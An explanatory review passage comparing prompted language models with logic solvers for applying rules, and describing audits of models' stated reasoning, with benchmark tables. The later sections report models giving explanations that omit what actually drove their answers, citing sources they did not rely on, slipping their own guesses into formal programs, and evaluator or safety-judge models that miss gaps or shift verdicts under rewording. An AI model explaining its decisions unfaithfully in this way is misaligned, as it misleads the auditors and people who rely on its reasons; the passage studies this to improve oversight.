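Statement(s) ∧ OutOfCourt(s) ∧ HasAssertion(s, a) ∧ IntroducedFor(s, l) ∧ ProvesTruth(s, l) → Hearsay(s)

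In words, an out-of-court statement is hearsay if someone introduces it, on a disputed issue, to prove that what it asserts is true. For example, a friend's statement that Tom was in town is hearsay if a witness repeats it in court to prove that he was there. Arthur's statement, in English, that Mary robbed a bank is not hearsay if a lawyer uses it to prove that Arthur knew English.

The other tasks were to decide whether a scientific abstract describes a method being applied to a given problem, and whether a claim about who may join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria. Each task had 94 test cases. The table shows average F1 scores for eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last column, each model extracted facts to the same specification but made the decision itself.

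| Task | Solved examples | Chain of thought | Extraction, then reasoner | Extraction, then model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 73% | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| Use of a method | 82% | 80% | 89% | 80% |
| Trial eligibility | 71% | 66% | 74% | 55% |
| Average | 75% | 74% | 80% | 70% |

The comparison between the last two columns comes closer than any in Policy-as-Logic to changing only what applies the rule. The reasoner added almost 10 points on average but less than one point on hearsay, where nearly all the difficulty is in judging what a statement is meant to prove.

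The 20-point gap on trial eligibility is not strong evidence against this, because the rule for that task involves hardly any logic. Its main condition is that the claim follows from the trial's criteria, which is the question the model has to answer, so the reasoner only returns the model's own judgement. The model evidently did worse when asked for a final decision because that decision often differed from the judgement it had already made. Using the reasoner avoided this second decision.

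Asking for more facts also hurt performance. The average fell from 80% to 75% when the model had to assess each condition and its opposite separately, for example whether a statement was made out of court and whether it was made in court. Compared with solved examples, the design raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average by 11 points but lowered the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's by 6.

On a fourth task, diagnosing infections of the nose and throat from symptoms, the design scored only 14.5%, while a prompt with solved examples scored 97.9%. The model extracted the symptoms correctly, but no solver could determine the diagnosis from the rules, because the same symptoms can fit several illnesses and a doctor has to weigh which is most likely.

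### Longer chains of reasoning

If prompted models fail when applying rules, a solver should help more as decisions take more steps. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) tested this in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*. In one condition, the model reasoned step by step to an answer. In the other, it translated the whole problem into first-order logic for a solver, with one attempt and no corrections. If the solver couldn't read the translation, the software guessed the answer.

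On ProofWriter, ProntoQA and LogicalDeduction, the solver made almost no difference to four strong models from 2025. Their average results changed by less than one point, because they already scored 96% or more without it. The researchers therefore generated problems that need up to 17 steps:

| Steps needed | Chain of thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
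| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

The abstract's figures of 62.2% for chain of thought and 76.7% for the solver are retention rates, not accuracies. A retention rate is the accuracy at 14 to 17 steps divided by the accuracy at one or two steps, which for chain of thought is 59.3 / 95.3.

The solver doesn't make more mistakes on long chains, so the drop in accuracy must come from the translations. A long problem has more sentences to translate, and if the model gives one predicate two different names, the chain breaks. At 14 to 17 steps, the solver condition was right on 98% of the problems whose answer was "uncertain" but on only 56% to 58% of those whose answer was true or false. A broken chain would produce this pattern, because a solver that can't reach a conclusion returns "uncertain". In a fee policy like Ana's, the same kind of break would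 let a passenger who owes a fee pay nothing.

A policy team would translate its rules once and could check the translation, so longer chains should reduce its accuracy less than they did in this test. But the test also favours the solver in one respect. The problems began as formulas that a language model turned into sentences, which may make them easy to turn back into formulas. Wang and colleagues therefore call the solver's advantage an upper bound. They also discarded problems on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's, which presumably favoured chain of thought.

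Some models are much better at reasoning through problems than at translating them into formulas. GPT-5-nano scored 99% on ProofWriter with chain of thought and 45% with the solver. Small versions of DeepSeek-R1 were instructed to write formulas but worked through the problems in prose instead, so the solver had nothing to run.

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) describes a subtler form of this, in which models work out part of the answer while they are supposed to be writing the program, then write their decisions into it. This is sometimes harmless or even necessary. But if a model decides that Ana owes nothing and adds that as a fact, the solver's derivation will look like a proof but depend on the model's guess. Policy-as-Logic guards against this by not showing the policy to the model that extracts the facts.

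### Getting the formal rules right

When a solver runs the rules, the result depends on how well the model translates them. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant, Nabi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simplified hospital insurance policy and nine claims. When asked directly whether the policy covered each claim, five of seven models got seven of the nine right (78%) in each of ten trials. The other two, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview, averaged 81% and 88%. When the models translated the policy and the claims into Prolog without guidance, the averages ranged from 41% to 89%, and only o1-preview did as well as before. DeepSeek-R1, for example, sometimes joined two exclusions with "and" where the policy meant "or", so a claimant injured while skydiving lost cover only if they were also 80 or over.

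When an expert guided the models by listing the facts that any claim would contain, such as the reason for the hospital stay, three of four models produced programs that decided all nine claims correctly in every trial. This 100% is not directly comparable with the 78%, because the claims in the guided test were already in Prolog and no model had to interpret them. The two claims that models most often got wrong when answering directly both required interpretation. One involved an off-duty police officer whose son bit him, and the other depended on whether an injury from punching someone counts as accidental. The guided result shows that a model can encode a short policy, but it doesn't show that the whole process is reliable.

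Longer provisions were harder to encode. On two sections of a student health plan about fertility treatment, OpenAI's o1 averaged 95% and 87%, while GPT-4o averaged 56% and 37%. One section sets a condition for women of 39 and older and another for women of 40 and older, and GPT-4o left out the first. DeepSeek-R1 once omitted a closing parenthesis, so its program would not run. The missing parenthesis is less dangerous than the missing condition, because someone will notice it before the program decides a claim. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones should encode such sections better.

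The choice of formal language matters as well. Beiser and colleagues had seven models translate logic problems into four languages and averaged the results on ProofWriter and ProntoQA:

| Language | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First-order logic in standard symbols | 65% |
| First-order logic in the format of NLTK, a Python library | 60% |
| Answer set programming | 54% |
| Pyke, a language of if-then rules | 46% |

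The first two use the same logic and the same solver and differ only in how the formulas are written. The gap between them is small enough to be chance, but the gap between the first and the last is not. The order also varied by model. Llama 8B averaged 7% with answer set programming and 55% with the NLTK format, while DeepSeek-R1, with the higher output limit, did best with answer set programming, at 89%. A team should therefore try more than one language with the model it plans to use.

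Models had particular trouble with the two negations in answer set programming. In the baggage policy, "-gold(ben)" means that Ben is known not to be a member, while "not gold(ben)" means only that nothing shows he is one. The models sometimes wrote both at once, which isn't valid. Using the wrong one would be valid but could change who pays.

Software can catch some of the mistakes a model makes when translating a rule into logic. In an example from *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model gets the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt" and a fixed vocabulary, and drafts a formal rule. A checker tests the draft and returns any error message so the model can correct it, for up to three attempts. A checker that tests only the rule's form would still accept "500 or more" in place of "above 500". Running the rule on a claim of exactly 500 francs would expose the mistake, just as a bag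 of exactly 23 kg would for a 23 kg weight limit.

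## Audits of the reasoning that models state

When a solver decides that Ana owes nothing, its list of steps shows how it reached that decision. A language model gives an answer and some text about it, such as "Rule 3 exempts gold members, so there is no fee". This text is a large part of the appeal of putting rules in a prompt, but whether an auditor can rely on it depends on three things: whether a person can read the rules, whether the answer states which rules were applied and why, and whether those rules caused the answer. A system can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

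### Can a person read the rules?

Rules that a program has mined from data can be hard to read even for people who know logic. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025), in *Rule2Text*, worked with rules from Freebase, a large database of facts whose predicates have names like "/travel/accommodation/price_range". They had language models turn the rules into sentences. Three raters then scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for correctness, meaning that it contained every part of the rule in the right logical order, and for clarity. One of Gemini's sentences was "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range." The averages for 100 rules were:

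| Model and prompt | Correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain prompt | 3.94 | 4.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the type of thing each variable stands for | 4.21 | 4.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with types and step-by-step reasoning | 4.28 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o mini, with types and step-by-step reasoning | 4.45 | 4.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with types and step-by-step reasoning | 4.67 | 4.70 |

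Giving the types helped correctness most, and better models made the sentences clearer. Solved examples made no real difference. In an earlier test on 100 other rules, the raters preferred the sentence written with examples for 49 and the one written without them for 51. Shorter rules also led to better sentences. Gemini averaged 4.80 for correctness on rules with one condition and 4.61 on rules with two.

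All three raters had worked with logic before and saw a concrete instance of each rule, so their scores don't show whether a check-in clerk would understand the sentences. A clear sentence can also describe the wrong rule. When Gemini had to work out the types from three examples, it took a rule about professional athletes to be about tennis players, because all three examples came from tennis. An auditor who read only that sentence would approve a narrower rule than the one in the system. Putting the sentence itself into the prompt prevents this mismatch, because the auditor and the model then have the same text.

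### Does the answer state its grounds?

In an example from *RGDT-Bench*, someone files a claim after the deadline. A valid waiver excuses the delay, but the claim isn't covered, so the right decision is to reject it. Two pieces of reasoning reach that decision:

| | Reasoning A | Reasoning B |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Missed, so reject | Missed, but the waiver excuses it |
| Coverage | Not mentioned | Not covered, so reject |
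| Decision | Reject (correct) | Reject (correct) |

A test that scores only decisions gives both full marks. But Reasoning A would also reject a covered claim with the same waiver, and if this claimant appealed, they would be contesting a false reason.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers collected cases about policies, contracts, administrative rules and basketball trades. Six open models answered each of 904 prompts 16 times, which gave 86,784 responses. GPT-5.6 Sol then listed the claims in each piece of reasoning, without access to the correct answer, and ordinary software compared the list with a reference warrant. The software makes five checks, illustrated here with Ana's case:

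| Check | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rule use | Each judgement rests on the rule that governs it | "Ana is exempt", with no rule given |
| Condition | The reasoning judges every required condition correctly | It never settles whether Ana is a gold member |
| Evidence | The facts of the case support each judgement | It calls Ana a gold member because she flies often |
| Aggregation | The judgements combine as the rules prescribe | It finds Ana exempt but never connects this to the fee |
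| Outcome | The final decision is right | It charges Ana |

A warrant is complete if it passes all five. The results for the test cases, which account for 17,280 of the responses, were:

| Model | Correct answers | Complete warrants | Correct answers with an incomplete warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 43.9% | 10.7% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 49.1% | 26.1% | 48.8% |
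| gpt-oss 20B | 74.4% | 47.9% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 77.7% | 56.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.8% | 63.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 87.7% | 66.6% | 24.8% |

The last column is a share of correct answers only. Larger models did better within each family, but even Qwen3.5 27B gave an incomplete warrant for a quarter of its correct answers. None of the responses came from the strongest commercial models, which might do better.

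An incomplete warrant can still be a good argument, because the standard requires more than a sufficient proof. In one contract case, the answer was "negative" if the contract contradicted any of three conditions. The model judged all three correctly and gave the right answer, but its final step mentioned only the contradicted condition. That step was logically valid, but the warrant failed the aggregation check. Without this check, the average share of incomplete warrants falls from 40.2% to 35.7%.

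Even that lower figure includes some valid shortcuts, since the condition check also fails a response that stops once one condition has settled the case. These shortcuts seem to be a minority, because of the 4,187 correct answers with incomplete warrants, 391 left out a required condition, while 1,237 judged one wrongly. The most common failure was in rule use, where a judgement lacked the rule it should have rested on, even though the rules were in the prompt.

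The automatic labels are fairly accurate. Three senior legal professionals reviewed 720 responses, and the labels matched their majority view on 87% of them. Agreement was highest on contracts (98%) and lowest on basketball trades (79%). Using the experts' labels instead changed the share of incomplete warrants by less than two percentage points in each of the four subjects, so the errors mostly cancel out in the totals. About one in eight individual labels is still wrong.

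Asking models for a fuller account of their reasoning made incomplete warrants only slightly less common. The original prompt already included an instruction to cite the rules and evidence they relied on. The researchers added an instruction to assess every condition and every applicable rule, and to explain how the judgements combine. The average share of incomplete warrants fell from 40.1% to 38.1% when the models wrote free prose, and to 38.8% when they filled in a form.

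### Can another model find the gaps?

A second model could review each explanation before anyone relies on it. *RGDT-Bench* tested 18 evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on correct answers only. Its measure, AUROC, is how often an evaluator scores a complete warrant higher than an incomplete one, so guessing gets 50%. The best evaluator reached 57.26%, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 56%.

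In one case, a benefit required that a soldier had received treatment and that the army had probably discharged him for disability. The facts stated only that he had lost a leg in service. The model wrote "He lost a leg, likely discharged" and correctly answered that there wasn't enough evidence, because the case didn't mention treatment. But the facts didn't support its claim about his discharge either. Three evaluators missed the unsupported claim and put the probability that this warrant was complete at 90% to 98%.

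The researchers then trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on the completeness labels, and it reached 69.24%. The same model trained only on whether answers were correct reached 58.87%, so most of the improvement came from the labels. The model trained on completeness labels still scored 66.84% against the experts' labels, so its advantage doesn't come only from learning the labelling software's quirks.

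Even this evaluator would be a weak filter. At the threshold the researchers chose, it caught 34% of the incomplete warrants and wrongly flagged 16% of the complete ones. If 40 of 100 correct answers have incomplete warrants, it would catch about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 60.

### Did the stated rules produce the answer?

Even a complete warrant may not show how the model reached its answer. The model could arrive at "no fee" from its prior and then write a flawless justification from the rules in the prompt. Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.

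Turpin and colleagues showed early on, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), that a model's stated reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. In one test, they made (A) the correct option in every solved example in the prompt. Models then chose (A) more often on new questions but gave other reasons for the choice.

Newer models, trained to reason at length, have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how often such models state that they used hints about the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that they did so in 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across twelve open models and depended more on a model's training method than on its size.

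In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) placed a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. To count as faithful, the model had to keep its reasoning and answer consistent, both with and without the flawed argument, or explain any change of position. The flawed argument also had to change the model's conclusion. By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs from twelve open reasoning models were unfaithful, mostly because of unexplained inconsistencies. Unfaithful outputs were less common in legal questions than in mathematics and code. Accuracy was only weakly related to faithfulness, so a model's high accuracy in a trial is little reason to trust its explanations.

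Taken literally, the standard counts against a model that openly rejects the planted mistake and keeps its correct answer, even though that is the right response, because the mistake had no effect. The 49.7% figure therefore isn't the share of explanations that mislead, and it shouldn't be compared with the results on hints.

A rule number in an answer works like a citation, and citations can be unfaithful too. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as faithful if its source supports the statement and the model relied on that source to produce it. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested citation faithfulness in small models that answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. They copied four words of an answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, then asked the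 question again.

In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After that answer was pasted into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still in the prompt. For the model without extra training in search, this happened with 9% to 15% of statements on questions based on Wikipedia and 3% on questions based on other web pages. The rules in an airline's policy often repeat one another's wording, so a model that writes "by Rule 3" may have matched words without applying the rule.

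### Changing a rule to see whether the model used it

Editing a model's reasoning is difficult with commercial systems, which often guard against it. Editing the rules in the prompt is easy, so an auditor can run a changed-rule test like the one in PLSemanticsBench. In an audit of explanations, the stated reason matters as well as the answer. Suppose the model has exempted Ana and cited the gold exception as Rule 3:

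| Change to the prompt | Expected if Rule 3 produced the answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | No fee, by Rule 3 | The answer varies |
| Rule 3 reworded, with the same meaning | No fee, by Rule 3 | The answer changes |
| Rule 3 deleted | Fee | No fee, perhaps still "by Rule 3" |
| Rule 3 charges gold members double | Double fee | No fee |
| An unrelated rule deleted | No fee, by Rule 3 | The answer or the cited rule changes |

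The rerun and the rewording are controls, because answers also change for reasons that have nothing to do with a rule's content. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured both effects in four small commercial models that judged whether AI agents had broken a safety policy. Their measure is simple:

excess changes = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change on a rerun

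Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", so the models did use what the policy required. But rewordings that three people had certified as equivalent also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the share that changed when the same prompt was rerun. In three of the four models, the most disruptive rewording moved the exceptions into a section at the front. In a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the rewordings changed no more verdicts than rerunning did. If an auditor edits the gold exception and 10% of a smaller model's answers change, that is weak evidence that the model used the exception, because a change in wording alone could have a similar effect.

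Khan and Bhuyan show how badly a missing control can mislead. In one version of their test, they pasted the words into a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Without the pasted words, the answer cited that passage in 100% of cases, because they had chosen only cited passages. With the pasted words, the new answer cited it somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, which would look like a powerful effect to a reader who didn't have the 100% figure for comparison.

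An unchanged answer can also mislead. In the late-claim example, deleting the deadline rule doesn't change the answer, because the lack of coverage still requires rejection. Reasoning A may still have relied entirely on the deadline. To find out, the auditor has to make the claim a covered one while keeping the late filing and the waiver, so that the suspected mistake determines the answer. A model that overlooks the waiver will then wrongly reject the claim.

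A program can help choose such changes. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes INTERPACT, a system that changes a piece of evidence and records whether the condition that evidence bears on changes too. With the rules held fixed, it also computes what the decision should be for every possible state of that condition. An auditor can then tell in advance which changes should alter the answer.

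Even a well-chosen change to a rule can show only that the answer depends on the rule, not that the model went through the steps it wrote down.

### Checking a decision against a logic program

Another kind of audit recomputes the decision. A logic program derives a result from the rules and the facts of the case, and software compares it with the model's. The program can only flag a mismatch. The model still makes the decision, unlike in Policy-as-Logic, where the solver does.

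Galitsky (2026), in *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification*, describes such a system, aimed mainly at medical answers. A language model translates the question and the background knowledge into facts and rules, such as:

```
complication(X) :- infection(X), immunosuppressed(X).
```

By this rule, a patient with an infection and a suppressed immune system has a complication. If the model's answer claims a complication, the program looks for facts that satisfy both conditions. Labels for time, source and confidence allow it to also test whether the infection came before the complication, whether an exception such as preventive treatment defeats the rule, and whether the evidence is strong enough. Each test returns "supported", "defeated" or "uncertain", so the auditor learns what is wrong with a claim.

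Galitsky tested the system on three sets of 1,000 answers. About 20 answers in each set contained an inconsistent detail. Plain logic programming detected these with F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.62, and the full system scored 0.69 to 0.85. On a harder set of synthetic patient complaints, written in the first person, the full system scored 0.33 and plain logic 0.39. Each set had so few errors that a handful of cases could change these scores considerably. The poor result on the synthetic complaints is still expected, because better logic can't make up for vague facts.

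The check is more useful when the program and the model make different mistakes. Suppose the model gets 10% of yes/no decisions wrong, the program gets 5% wrong, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 14% of cases. If a person decides all of those correctly, only the 0.5% that both got wrong will remain. But if one language model writes both the answer and the program, it may misread a date the same way twice. If shared misreadings cause both to get 3% of decisions wrong, comparing them will not reveal any of those errors. An airline can reduce shared errors by translating its policy once, having a person check the translation, and using a different model to extract the facts.

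The software should also compare the judgements behind the final decision. A program that correctly handles the late claim rejects it for lack of coverage, while Reasoning A rejects it for lateness. Comparing only the decisions would miss this difference. If the model must report its judgements on the deadline, the waiver and the coverage separately, the software can compare each with the program's and flag the missing waiver. The small effect of the forms in *RGDT-Bench* suggests that a model won't always fill in these fields properly, but software can easily detect a blank one.

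An auditor then has a list of disputed cases, the condition each dispute depends on, and a derivation to rerun after any correction to the rules. This helps most when a customer wants to know whether a fee is due, because the program's derivation justifies the charge whatever the model did. The derivation can't explain why the model gave its answer, so if the complaint is that the model treats some passengers worse than others, the auditor has to go back to changing the prompt and comparing the answers.
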